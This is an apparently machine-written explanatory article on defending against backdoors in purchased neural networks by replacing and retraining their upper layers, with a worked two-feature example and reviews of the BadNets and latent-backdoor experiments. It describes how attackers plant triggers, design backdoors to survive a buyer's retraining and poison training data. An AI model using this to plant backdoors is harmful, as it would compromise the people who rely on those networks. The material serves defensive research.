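# Replacing and retraining the upper layers of a procured neural network to remove backdoors

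## What is replaced, what is kept, and why a buyer would do it

Partial retraining is a defence against backdoors in a neural network that someone else has trained. A backdoored network works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of an attacker's choosing when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular word in a text. The buyer keeps the network's lower layers, reinitializes some or all of the upper layers (overwrites their trained weights with random values), and trains these layers on other data, hoping that this removes the backdoor.

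Buyers get neural networks from others because training them is expensive. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two ways to do this. A buyer can send a network design and training data to an outside company and get trained weights back, or download a trained network from a public repository and adapt it. In both cases the result is a procured network, meaning one whose original training the buyer did not see. The buyer can try to counter a backdoor in it with trusted data, which are examples and labels that the buyer has collected or checked and believes are free of tampering.

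### The head, the kept layers and the cut

A network computes in layers, each working on the output of the layer below. For a classifier it is convenient to write the whole as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where x is the input, φ is the lower part, which turns the input into a list of numbers known as features, and g is the head, which turns the features into a score for each class. The names vary. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) has a "backbone" and a "head", and places the head of most image networks in their last block, one or more fully connected layers. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, have a "feature extractor" φ and a linear classifier on top, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features.

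The buyer decides where φ ends and g begins. The small network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits illustrates why the choice matters. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The right-hand column gives the number of trainable parameters in each layer, including one bias per filter or neuron.

| Layer, from bottom to top | Output | Trainable numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
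| First convolution (16 filters) | 16 maps of 24 × 24 | 416 |
| First pooling | 16 maps of 12 × 12 | 0 |
| Second convolution (32 filters) | 32 maps of 8 × 8 | 12,832 |
| Second pooling | 32 maps of 4 × 4, or 512 numbers | 0 |
| First fully connected layer | 512 numbers | 262,656 |
| Output layer | 10 class scores | 5,130 |

The cut is the layer above which the buyer reinitializes everything. With the cut at the first fully connected layer, only the output layer is new, and the buyer replaces under 2% of the network's 281,034 trainable parameters. Moving the cut down one step, to the second pooling layer, raises the share to 95%, although both convolutional layers are kept. The number of layers replaced is therefore a poor guide to how much of the supplier's training is gone. While training the new layers, the buyer can either freeze the weights of the kept layers or let them change too.

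### Measuring a backdoor

In the same digit network, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as a trigger. They took ordinary training images of one digit, added the pixel, changed the label to another digit, and mixed the results into the training set. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The honestly trained network reached 99.5%, and the error of the tampered ones was at most 0.17 percentage points higher. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker wants, and here it was at least 99.91%. Ordinary acceptance testing misses a backdoor because a buyer who checks a delivered network on held-out images measures only clean accuracy. A defence has to be judged on both measures, since erasing everything the network learned would also remove the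 backdoor.

The usual attack success rate can overstate an attack's effect when a task has few classes. If the attacker's target is "no tumour", every healthy tissue sample that the network correctly calls healthy counts as a success, even if the trigger did nothing. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a stricter "flip" rate, which excludes inputs that truly belong to the target class and counts a success only where the network gave a different answer before the trigger was added. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, one older attack scored 57% by the usual measure but 1.9% by the strict one, because nearly all of its apparent successes were images that the network would have called "no tumour" anyway.

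### Four ways to retrain, from least to most

The smallest change is to put a new linear head on frozen layers. A linear head has few weights to learn, so the buyer needs only a small number of labelled examples of each class. Training the head also takes little computation. The frozen layers always give the same features for the same image, so in *Beyond Backbone Backpropagation*, Vila-Cruz, Morán-Fernández and Bolón-Canedo (2026) run each image through them once, store the features, and then train only the head. An ordinary processor without a graphics card can do that training. Their head is somewhat larger than a linear one, but it accounts for only 0.025% of the computation in ResNet-50, a common image network. However, the features were learned on other data and may fit the buyer's images badly. Vila-Cruz and colleagues compensate by adjusting the normalization layers inside φ, so their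 kept layers are not strictly frozen.

Reinitializing the supplier's head clears old behavior that continued training would leave in place. Plain gradient descent changes the weights of a linear head only along combinations of the training examples' feature vectors. With 30 trusted images and 512 features, most directions in feature space get no update, so whatever the old head did along those directions stays.

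This first option is how people already use an encoder, a pretrained network that outputs features and comes without a task-specific head. It is harder to apply to generative language models because they have no separate classification head to discard.

A buyer can also reinitialize several upper layers and keep the rest frozen. The new layers can learn combinations of features that a linear head cannot, but they have more weights to fit, so they need more labelled data or stronger measures against overfitting. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) retrained a head of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on a small set of clean images, randomly switching off half the units during training and softening the labels. They argue that this works because the head is small and the layers below already supply good features. However, their defender also ran the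 original training and added a task designed to keep the backdoor out of the lower layers, which a buyer of finished weights cannot do.

A buyer can go further by replacing the head and then fine-tuning the whole network, so that all layers may change. This can use the same labelled data, though Vila-Cruz and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning on small medical datasets may overfit. It takes more computation because every training step runs through the whole network, but the amount is still small. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) fine-tuned open image models to recognize British wildlife. A full training run took 44 minutes with one model and 91 minutes with another, which used 0.39 kWh of electricity and 4.4 GB of graphics memory.

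Fine-tuning is often more accurate than the alternatives. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares three strategies on a task with only 30 training images, averaged over eight runs. Training a small network from scratch gave 63.6% accuracy, a new linear head on frozen layers 69.5%, and fine-tuning 76.7%. The fine-tuning run used a learning rate about 30 times smaller for the lower layers than for the head, because large updates from so few examples would destroy useful features. For a buyer worried about backdoors, the drawback is that small updates also keep any harmful weights in those layers close to their supplied values.

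Last, the buyer can retrain everything, keeping the network's design but none of its weights. This removes any backdoor in the weights, but not one built into the network's structure, a type that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Pretraining the largest version of Meta's image encoder *DINOv3* (2025) takes 61,440 hours on H100 graphics processors and 47 MWh of electricity, roughly 120,000 times the energy of the longer wildlife run. (The comparison is loose, because the wildlife project must have used a much smaller model to fit in 4.4 GB.) A buyer with only a small trusted dataset could manage the computing but would get a poor network, as the 63.6% above suggests.

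### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Besides their price, the first three options are attractive because the buyer need not know what the trigger looks like, which output the attacker wants, or whether there is a backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call such defences "blind" removal because they treat clean and tampered networks alike. Some blind methods still have to guess where the damage is. Pruning, for instance, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that backdoors use them, but Wang and colleagues found such guesses noisy and sometimes wrong. Replacing a whole block of layers still requires a guess about depth, but not about individual neurons.

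Buyers also have a theoretical reason not to rely on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only query it cannot feasibly find an input where it differs from the original. For two simple families of networks, the paper also proves that even full access to the weights and training data does not help detect the backdoor.

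*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that backdoors planted only by mislabelling training examples, the everyday kind, cannot be hidden in this strong sense. A defender with full access to the network can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, given as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. A buyer with a freshly delivered network usually has no triggered examples, but can retrain the upper layers without them.

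*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove backdoors without detecting them, provided the correct labels follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Its methods only query the network and do not replace layers, so they support the general idea but not this procedure. Some of the backdoors in the 2022 work persist when the buyer continues gradient training on the delivered weights. That result does not settle whether overwriting weights with random values, which is a different operation, would remove them.

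### What has to be true for it to work

The procedure rests on the assumption that the harmful association sits above the cut. For a backdoor to work, the network has to recognize the trigger and turn that recognition into the attacker's output. If both happen above the cut, the kept layers produce nearly the same features with and without the trigger, so a new head can barely respond to it. If recognition happens below the cut, replacing the head removes the link to the output, but the features still encode the trigger, and a new head may learn to respond to it again even from clean data.

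Early evidence gave reason to doubt the strong form of the assumption. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, and replacing the upper layers leaves those filters in place wherever the cut is made. Wang and colleagues make the general point that poisoned examples can affect any neuron, because ordinary training does nothing to confine their effect to the upper layers. Experiments are needed to show how often a new head uses what remains, and the answer depends a good deal on who planted the backdoor and what they expected the buyer to do.

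### Three kinds of supplier

The unwitting supplier is honest but has trained the model on poisoned data. Large training sets come from the open web, where outsiders can plant material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that as few as 250 poisoned documents gave language models a backdoor, at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attacker in this case controls only some of the training examples, not the training run or the finished weights.

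The unprepared attacker is a supplier who plants a backdoor on purpose but expects the buyer to use the network as delivered, so any part of the backdoor that survives partial retraining does so by accident. This attacker can choose the data, the training method and the weights, and Gao and colleagues rate the success of such attacks as very high, often close to 100%. The one-pixel digit networks are examples. The attacker can also be someone other than the named supplier who swaps the file on its way to the buyer. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found 22 entries linked from a popular model repository that listed no checksum for detecting a swap.

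A prepared attacker designs the backdoor with the buyer's retraining in mind. One early method, the latent backdoor, ties the trigger to features in an inner layer instead of to an output class, and the buyer's new head then connects those features to the output. It works only if the buyer leaves that layer alone. Jin and colleagues note that its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when all layers were tuned. Their attack removes this weakness by leaving a dormant backdoor in the delivered encoder, which the buyer activates by fine-tuning the entire network on clean data, with success rates of up to 97%. The attacker must anticipate the buyer's task well enough to collect similar data in advance. This restricts the attack, but only weakly where the task is easy to guess, as with a hospital that reads chest X-rays.

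## When a new head inherits a trigger: a worked example

It may seem odd that a head could respond to a trigger that appeared nowhere in its training data. Two features are enough to show how this happens. Suppose the kept layers are frozen and reduce every input to two numbers, s and t. Feature s is the class signal: −1 for class A and +1 for class B. Feature t is 0 on every clean input. The buyer puts a new linear head on top, which computes

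z = w_s·s + w_t·t

and outputs B if z is positive and A if z is negative. Both weights start at random values, and the buyer trains them on clean data only. Say that training brings w_s to 2, so that a clean B scores +2 and a clean A scores −2. Whether a trigger now works depends on what it does to s and t.

### A separate channel

Suppose the trigger leaves s unchanged and sets t to 10. An input from class A with the trigger then scores −2 + 10·w_t, so its label flips to B whenever w_t is above 0.2.

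Training on clean data does nothing to settle w_t. Because t is 0 in every training example, the gradient for w_t is always 0, and the weight keeps its random starting value however long the buyer trains. In larger networks the same thing happens to whole sets of weights, for which *Minnorm training* (2018) uses the term "frozen subspace". The starting value therefore decides the outcome:

| Starting value of w_t | Score of a triggered A | Score of a triggered B |
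| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2, correct | +2, correct |
| +0.3 | −2 + 3 = +1, wrong | +2 + 3 = +5, correct |
| −0.3 | −2 − 3 = −5, correct | +2 − 3 = −1, wrong |

If w_t starts negative, the trigger can't turn A into B, but it can turn B into A. If the buyer draws the starting w_t uniformly between −0.5 and +0.5, the trigger turns A into B for 30% of random seeds, turns B into A for another 30%, and does nothing for the remaining 40%. Real text encoders can behave this way. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) found that a trigger's target label changed with the seed.

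An attacker who can also poison the head's training data can make the new head respond to the trigger, rather than relying on chance. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that when some feature is 0 on all clean data and the trigger makes it non-zero, enough mislabelled examples containing the trigger will plant a working backdoor. Training the head on trusted data removes the attacker's control over its weight on that feature, but still leaves that weight to chance.

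The buyer cannot find out which value has come up by chance by testing on clean inputs, because all three heads in the table give identical scores whenever t is 0. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for poisoned linear models. If clean data have no component along the poison's direction, the poisoned model and the clean one agree on every clean input.

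### Zero starts and weight decay

The simplest remedy is to initialize the head to zero. This works for a linear head because w_s still receives a gradient and trains normally, while w_t stays at 0.

Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also works given enough time. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step multiplies w_t by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999. Training on clean data keeps pushing w_s back up, but not w_t. If w_t starts at 0.3, it drops below the critical value of 0.2 after about 400 steps and reaches about 0.11 after 1,000. A triggered A then scores −2 + 1.1 = −0.9, so the head labels it correctly again.

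This takes roughly 1 / (step size × decay strength) steps, which is 1,000 here. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this form for networks of several linear layers in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*. In their experiments, networks trained without decay stayed more sensitive to noise. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports that unused weights also decay exponentially under AdamW, a widely used training algorithm.

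Many real training runs are too short, or use too small a step size, for weight decay to help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a text encoder with a step size of 0.00002, for about 10,500 steps on their largest dataset. With those settings, a decay strength of 0.01 would shrink an unused weight by only 0.2% over the whole run.

Real features are seldom exactly 0 on every clean input. If t varies slightly in a way unrelated to the class, this noise tends to shrink w_t during training, as weight decay would. With squared error as the loss, noise in t with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks w_t at the same average rate as a decay strength of 0.01, since 0.1² = 0.01. An attacker would therefore prefer a feature that varies as little as possible on clean data. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, similarly conclude that triggers in poisoned training sets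 work best along the directions in which clean data vary least. They prove this for linear models and also observe it in an image network.

### A collision

Now suppose that the trigger makes the kept layers give a class A input the features of a class B input, s = +1 and t = 0. The head receives the same two numbers for both inputs, so it gives them the same label. Any head that classifies the class B input correctly therefore misclassifies the triggered class A input. This is true whatever the kind of head, its starting weights, the amount of trusted data or the decay strength. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) built their latent backdoor on this argument in *Regula Sub-rosa*, including a version for face recognition.

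The match need not be exact. Let ε be the distance between the features of the triggered input and those of some real B. A linear head computes one score per class, each with its own list of weights. Call the lead of B's score over a rival's, measured on the real B, the margin. Moving the features by ε can change that lead by at most ε times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight lists. So the triggered input also gets label B if, for every rival class,

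margin > ε × ‖w_B − w_rival‖

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves this condition to guarantee that small disturbances cannot change a correct label. In a collision, the same inequality guarantees an error because it prevents small disturbances from changing the attacker's label.

For the head with w_s = 2 and w_t = 0.3, the difference between the two classes' weight lists is (2, 0.3), which has length 2.02. A real B at (1, 0) has a margin of 2. If the trigger moves a class A input only part of the way, to (0.4, 0.3), its distance from the real B is √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67. Since 0.67 × 2.02 = 1.36 is less than 2, the head must label it B, and its score of 0.8 + 0.09 = 0.89 confirms this. The same holds for any triggered input within 2 / 2.02 = 0.99 of the real B. Beyond that distance the condition guarantees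 nothing, and the label depends on the input's direction from the real B. An input at (1, 1.2) is still labelled B, but one at (−0.2, 0) is labelled A.

Larger weights would not help the buyer. Doubling all of them doubles both sides of the inequality.

### Erasure

A trigger can also erase the class signal without replacing it, so that s and t are both 0. The score is then 0, on the boundary, and the small remaining noise determines the label. About half the triggered inputs of each class are misclassified. Accuracy falls, but the attacker cannot steer inputs to a chosen label.

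Erasure can look like a half-working backdoor. An experimenter who adds the trigger to class A inputs and counts the B answers will report an attack success rate of about 50%. Adding the trigger to class B inputs as well distinguishes the two, because erasure changes about half of those answers to A, whereas the collision above changes none. If the head adds a constant to its score, as most real heads do, all erased inputs may land in one class, but the buyer's training data determine which one.

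Some untargeted attacks work by means other than erasure. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduces an attack in which a Post-it note makes a traffic sign detector confuse three kinds of sign, with no particular wrong answer intended. The tampered network was right on less than 1% of triggered signs. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time if the three kinds were equally common, so the network was either steering away from the correct answer or failing to find the signs at all. Nothing in clean training data would teach a new head to steer away from the correct answer.

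### What each case predicts

The three cases respond differently when the buyer changes the procedure. In the table, the critical layer is where t first appears, where the triggered features first match those of class B, or where s is lost, depending on the case.

| | Another random seed | Cut moved below the critical layer | Kept layers allowed to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate channel | Target changes, or the trigger does nothing | Trigger stops working | Little effect |
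| Collision | Same target every time | Trigger stops working | Match may drift apart |
| Erasure | Accuracy falls every time | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy may partly recover |

Moving the cut down helps in all three cases because the clean examples cannot teach the new layers the tampering again. But the buyer does not know where the critical layer is. If the new cut is still above that layer, a collision survives unchanged, and a separate channel gets new random weights between t and the output.

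The predictions in the last column are the least certain. If a neuron is inactive on all clean inputs, clean training gives no gradient to the weights that feed it, so unfreezing those weights should achieve little. In a collision, clean inputs use the same weights as triggered ones. Training then changes those weights and may separate the features, but only by accident, because separating them does not lower the loss on clean data.

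Liu and colleagues' experiments support this only in part. They fine-tuned three tampered networks on clean data without replacing the head. The attack success rate on traffic signs fell only from 99% to 92%, as expected if the trigger used a separate channel. But it fell from 77% to 44% on speech and from 100% to 0% on faces, even though the face network had neurons that responded only to the trigger. They then built versions in which clean and triggered inputs used the same neurons, which should have made fine-tuning more effective. The rate did fall further for traffic signs, from 90% to 42%, but for speech it fell from 78% to 52%, a smaller drop than before.

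More clean data may not help much either. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), ordinary fine-tuning on all the available clean samples improved clean performance but left the weights in a region where the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights away from their supplied values helped more.

### What two features leave out

A head with several layers complicates the separate channel. Feature t now feeds many hidden units, each through its own random weight, and clean data still give none of those weights a gradient. The buyer can't start every weight at zero, because such a head would not train properly. An exact collision defeats any head, linear or nonlinear. For a near match, let L be the most that the head's output can change per unit of distance between features. *CANDOR* (2026), a study of medical image encoders, shows that a head can put two inputs on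 opposite sides of its threshold, each at least m away from it, only if their features are at least 2m/L apart. With L = 2, scoring a real B at +1 and a triggered A at −1 requires a distance of at least 1. Some head can always separate two inputs whose features differ, but nothing in clean data trains the buyer's head to do so. *TrojanZoo* (2020) notes that most heads are simple, often a single layer, and behave almost linearly, so the linear case covers much of what is used in practice.

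Normalization layers can make a separate channel much worse. Batch normalization, the usual kind in image networks, subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. It adds a small constant to the variance, commonly 0.00001, to prevent division by zero. If these statistics come from the buyer's clean data, t has a variance of 0, so the layer divides it by √0.00001, or about 0.003. The trigger's value of 10 becomes roughly 3,160. A weight of 0.001 is then enough to flip a class A input, and the decay that took 400 steps in the original example would take more than 6,000.

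The prediction about seeds can also fail when a network uses batch normalization. When Zhang and colleagues added it to an image network, all their triggers pushed inputs towards the same class in two of three tasks. They guess that the normalization layers had stored the backdoor.

Real triggers may not fit just one case. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs use, or by changing how strongly they respond. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a formula that covers such overlap for a linear head fitted to clean, noisy data. Suppose each class average lies 2 noise units from the boundary and the trigger shifts the features by 4 units. If the shift is unrelated to the class signal, 2.3% of triggered inputs get the wrong label, the same as without a trigger. The figure rises to 50% if the shift is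 at 60 degrees to the direction that leads straight to the other class, and to 97.7% if it is along that direction. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor, because a clean classifier already has the weakness. It becomes one for a buyer if the supplier has trained the kept layers to turn a small sticker into a shift of that size.

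## Traffic signs and faces: new upper layers on a frozen base

Two early experiments on image networks measured how much of a backdoor survives when a buyer trains the upper layers and leaves the rest frozen. In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested a backdoor they had made without retraining in mind, which behaves much like a separate channel in the worked example. Two years later, Yao and colleagues tested one made for buyers who retrain this way, which they designed to be what the worked example calls a collision.

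### From US signs to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues started with a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. Five convolutional layers compute features of the photograph, a small side network proposes regions that may contain a sign, and three fully connected layers classify each region. The training set had 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs.

The trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of a sign. The poisoned training images had random wrong labels because the attack was meant to cause errors rather than a particular answer. The delivered network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for an honestly trained detector. On signs without the square, its accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained detector.

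The buyer in the experiment wanted to recognize Swedish signs, which the dataset sorts into five categories. This buyer froze the convolutional layers, widened the output layer from three classes to five, reinitialized all three fully connected layers and trained them on clean Swedish images. In the 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues call this common practice and cite several popular tutorials that recommended it for buyers with little data. Based on the layer sizes they list, the three new layers hold about 93% of the detector's weights.

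They did the same with an honestly trained US detector for comparison. The table gives accuracies in percent, except in the last column. That column shows how many percentage points more the square lowered accuracy in the network with the backdoored base than in the one with the honestly trained base.

| Swedish category | Honest base, clean | Honest base, with square | Backdoored base, clean | Backdoored base, with square | Extra loss |
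| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | 72.7 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 10.8 |

The buyer could not have detected the backdoor from clean accuracy. The network with the backdoored base scored 2.2 points higher than the one with the clean base, though Gu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

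With the square, the backdoored base lost 13.3 points. The honest base lost 2.5, since a sticker can cause errors in any network. The backdoor therefore accounts for the other 10.8 points. The effect varied a lot between categories. Even the honest network lost 17.3 points on warning signs, so most of the damage there came from the sticker, while on mandatory signs most of it came from the backdoor.

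The backdoor therefore made the buyer's network less accurate on triggered signs but didn't let an attacker choose the label. The network was wrong on almost every triggered sign before the retraining and right on 61.6% of them afterwards. Gu and colleagues also made US detectors that labelled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but the Swedish network has no speed-limit class for such an attack to target. Their results for the Swedish network give only accuracy, so they don't show whether the wrong answers were spread across classes or concentrated in one.

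### The neurons that carried it across

Gu and colleagues checked what had survived by comparing the average activity of the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered signs. In the US network, three groups of neurons were active only when the square was present, and the square did not affect the other neurons. The same three groups still responded to the square on Swedish signs after the Swedish training, which could not change them because the layer was frozen.

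This closely matches the case of the separate channel, where clean data also don't determine how the new head responds to the trigger. That would explain why accuracy fell even though the attacker didn't control the answer.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) provides indirect support from knowledge distillation, a different kind of reuse in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one. Here the new network learned from clean images only, and conventional backdoors that had worked nearly every time in the original almost never worked in the copy, because clean images rarely use the features that such backdoors depend on. For the same reason, if a buyer keeps the supplier's layers and retrains on clean data, those features stay largely as the supplier left them.

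The experiment doesn't show how low the cut needed to be to remove the backdoor. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters for the trigger in the first layer. They found none in the traffic sign networks, and suggest that this is partly because signs appear at many sizes and angles. The network might instead detect the square through several layers combined. If so, a cut in the middle of the convolutional layers might have removed the detector, but they didn't try one.

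### Amplifying the signal

Gu and colleagues then tested what an attacker could gain by making these neurons respond more strongly. Before handing over the US network, they multiplied the weights feeding the three groups by a factor, and they repeated the Swedish training for each factor they tried.

| Factor | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with square (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
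| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Both accuracies fall as the factor rises. At a factor of 20, clean accuracy is 6.6 points below the unamplified network's and 4.4 below the honest network's. Gu and colleagues call this a 3% drop in their text, which matches neither comparison. Their headline figure, that the square makes the Swedish network 25% worse on average, also seems to come from this amplified version, because it matches the difference between the amplified network's 45.1% accuracy with the square and the honest network's 70.2%.

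The fall in clean accuracy suggests that the neurons also respond slightly to clean signs, since amplifying neurons that were inactive on those signs would not have lowered it. This limits how much the attacker can gain from amplification. Beyond a factor of 50 the gap hardly grows, so further amplification reduces accuracy on clean and triggered signs about equally. At a factor of 100, clean accuracy is 13.3 points below that of the honest network, which a buyer who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably notice.

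### A backdoor for a class that does not exist yet

Yao and colleagues believed that retraining completely disrupts an ordinary backdoor, because the buyer discards the label that the trigger points to. They proposed the latent backdoor to get around this. Gu's result suggests that retraining removes the label but not all of the damage.

This backdoor ties the trigger to inner features, so its target doesn't have to be a class in the delivered network. Suppose an attacker wants to pass as a particular employee of a company that plans to install face recognition. The attacker publishes a network that recognizes celebrities, altered so that any face with the trigger produces the employee's features at an inner layer. The network has no class for the employee yet, so a buyer who checks every output class finds no backdoor. Later the company adds the employee as a class and trains a new head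 on clean photographs. The network then identifies any face with the trigger as the employee.

The attacker has to guess the target in advance, obtain a few images of it, and know which layers the buyer will freeze. Publishers of pretrained networks usually recommend which layers to freeze, so the attacker can recommend the ones that suit the attack. Yao and colleagues note that Google and Facebook told users in tutorials to train only the last layer. According to *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, freezing is still normal with today's large pretrained networks, where users typically train only small added modules.

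Yao and colleagues tested four tasks. In each, the trigger was a square covering 4% of the image, and they tied it to the highest frozen layer.

| Task | Supplied network recognizes | Buyer's network recognizes | Layers frozen | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy from an honest base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
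| Traffic signs | 43 kinds of German sign | 17 kinds of US sign | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | About 2,600 people | 65 other people | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | Faces of the same 2,600 | Irises of 520 people | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The attack success rates were measured on triggered images that the attacker had collected, and these did not always show things the buyer's network was meant to recognize. In the digit task, for example, the images showed zeros to fours, but the network classified only fives to nines. Yao and colleagues report matching rates when they added the trigger to the buyer's own test images.

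They call the clean accuracy comparable to that from an honest base. This is fair for three of the tasks, where accuracy was slightly higher, but the face network lost 5.6 points. A buyer who had also tried an honest base would see the difference, but most buyers don't have one to compare with. The loss may come from how they planted the backdoor, since they retrained the face network on only 31 of its original 2,600 people to save computation.

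### How well the attacker has to know the buyer

The attacker used only about 50 images of the target for the digit, traffic sign and face tasks, and three for the iris task. With a single image, the average attack success rate fell to 46.6% for digits, 70.1% for traffic signs, 78.6% for irises and 92.4% for faces. Yao and colleagues think the attack worked better on the larger networks because their features can be adjusted more freely. The networks that people publish for reuse are usually large.

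In those tests, the attacker's images of the target came from the same source as the buyer's training data, which favors the attacker, so Yao and colleagues ran three more realistic tests. To attack a network for US traffic signs, they photographed stop signs on the street with smartphones, and the success rate was still 100%. To attack an iris scanner trained on phone photographs of eight volunteers, they cropped the target's eyes from five headshots, and the success rate was 90.8%.

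In the third test, on politicians' faces, the attacker used ten low-resolution headshots of the target from Google, while the buyer trained on frames from high-resolution videos of members of Congress. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. An attacker unsure which politician would matter could plant several backdoors at once. The success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine.

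The attack was more sensitive to the choice of trigger. On traffic signs, squares with random patterns gave success rates below 20%. Before changing any weights, the attacker had to compute a pattern that pushed images towards the target's features. The yellow square in Gu's experiment was arbitrary by comparison.

### Why the latent backdoor survived better

The traffic sign tasks in the two papers are fairly comparable. In both, the buyer adapted a model from one country's signs to another's by freezing all the convolutional layers and training all the fully connected ones on clean data. In Gu's experiment, the adapted model mislabeled 38.4% of triggered signs and 25.1% of clean signs, counting any wrong label. In Yao's, the model gave every triggered sign the label that the attacker had chosen.

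Gu's buyer reinitialized every layer above the cut, while Yao's buyer reinitialized only the output layer and started the fully connected layer below it from the supplier's weights. Starting from those weights might have helped the attack, but it's unlikely to explain the result, because a collision works whatever weights the head starts from.

A better explanation is what the new head learned from clean data. It learned nothing about Gu's square from the Swedish signs, but training on clean images of the target led it to give the answer that Yao's attacker wanted.Ყao's attack therefore becomes more reliable as the head gets better at recognizing the target.

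### Tuning the layers underneath

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face task, and three of them failed. Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished network, produced a pattern quite unlike the real one. Pruning inactive neurons began to reduce the attack's success rate only after a quarter of the neurons were gone, and eventually cut clean accuracy to below 11.5%. Blurring every input reduced the attack's success rate to under 20% only when it also reduced clean accuracy to below 65%.

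Training more layers did stop the attack. The backdoor was at layer 14 of 16, and the buyer could choose how many layers to leave frozen. Once the buyer tuned any layer before the 14th, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the slides for their conference talk, Yao, Li and colleagues say that tuning layer 14 itself is also enough. This fits their explanation that the attack works only if all of the first 14 layers stay fixed.

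The buyer fine-tuned these extra layers from their supplied values rather than reinitializing them. The worked example gave no guarantee that this would help, but the match between triggered faces and the target's faces seems to have been fragile enough for ordinary training to break it. An attacker who expected the fine-tuning could try to make the match harder to break.

Clean accuracy fell as the buyer tuned more layers on the same 6,000 or so photographs. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They regard tuning every layer as ideal, since the buyer doesn't know where the backdoor is, but doubt that this is practical for someone who reuses a network for lack of data. As a compromise, they suggest finding the lowest layer that a realistic attacker could use, if necessary by running the attack on the downloaded network, and tuning from that layer upwards.

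That compromise depends on how low a layer an attacker can target. In Yao's experiments, the lowest workable layer was the first fully connected layer for digits, faces and irises, and the last convolutional layer for traffic signs. Attack success dropped sharply below those layers. Yao mainly attributes this to the number of features to match. Layer 14 of the face network outputs 4,096 numbers, but the convolutional layer just beneath it outputs about 25,000, and the search for weights that would make the triggered images match the target often failed to converge.

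Yao and colleagues present this as a limit of their own data and computing rather than of the method. They left open whether an attacker with many more images and processors could get the backdoor into an earlier layer, in which case the buyer would have to tune more of the network, possibly all of it. A buyer who relied on their result and tuned only the top three layers of a face network would be assuming that no supplier had managed this since 2019.

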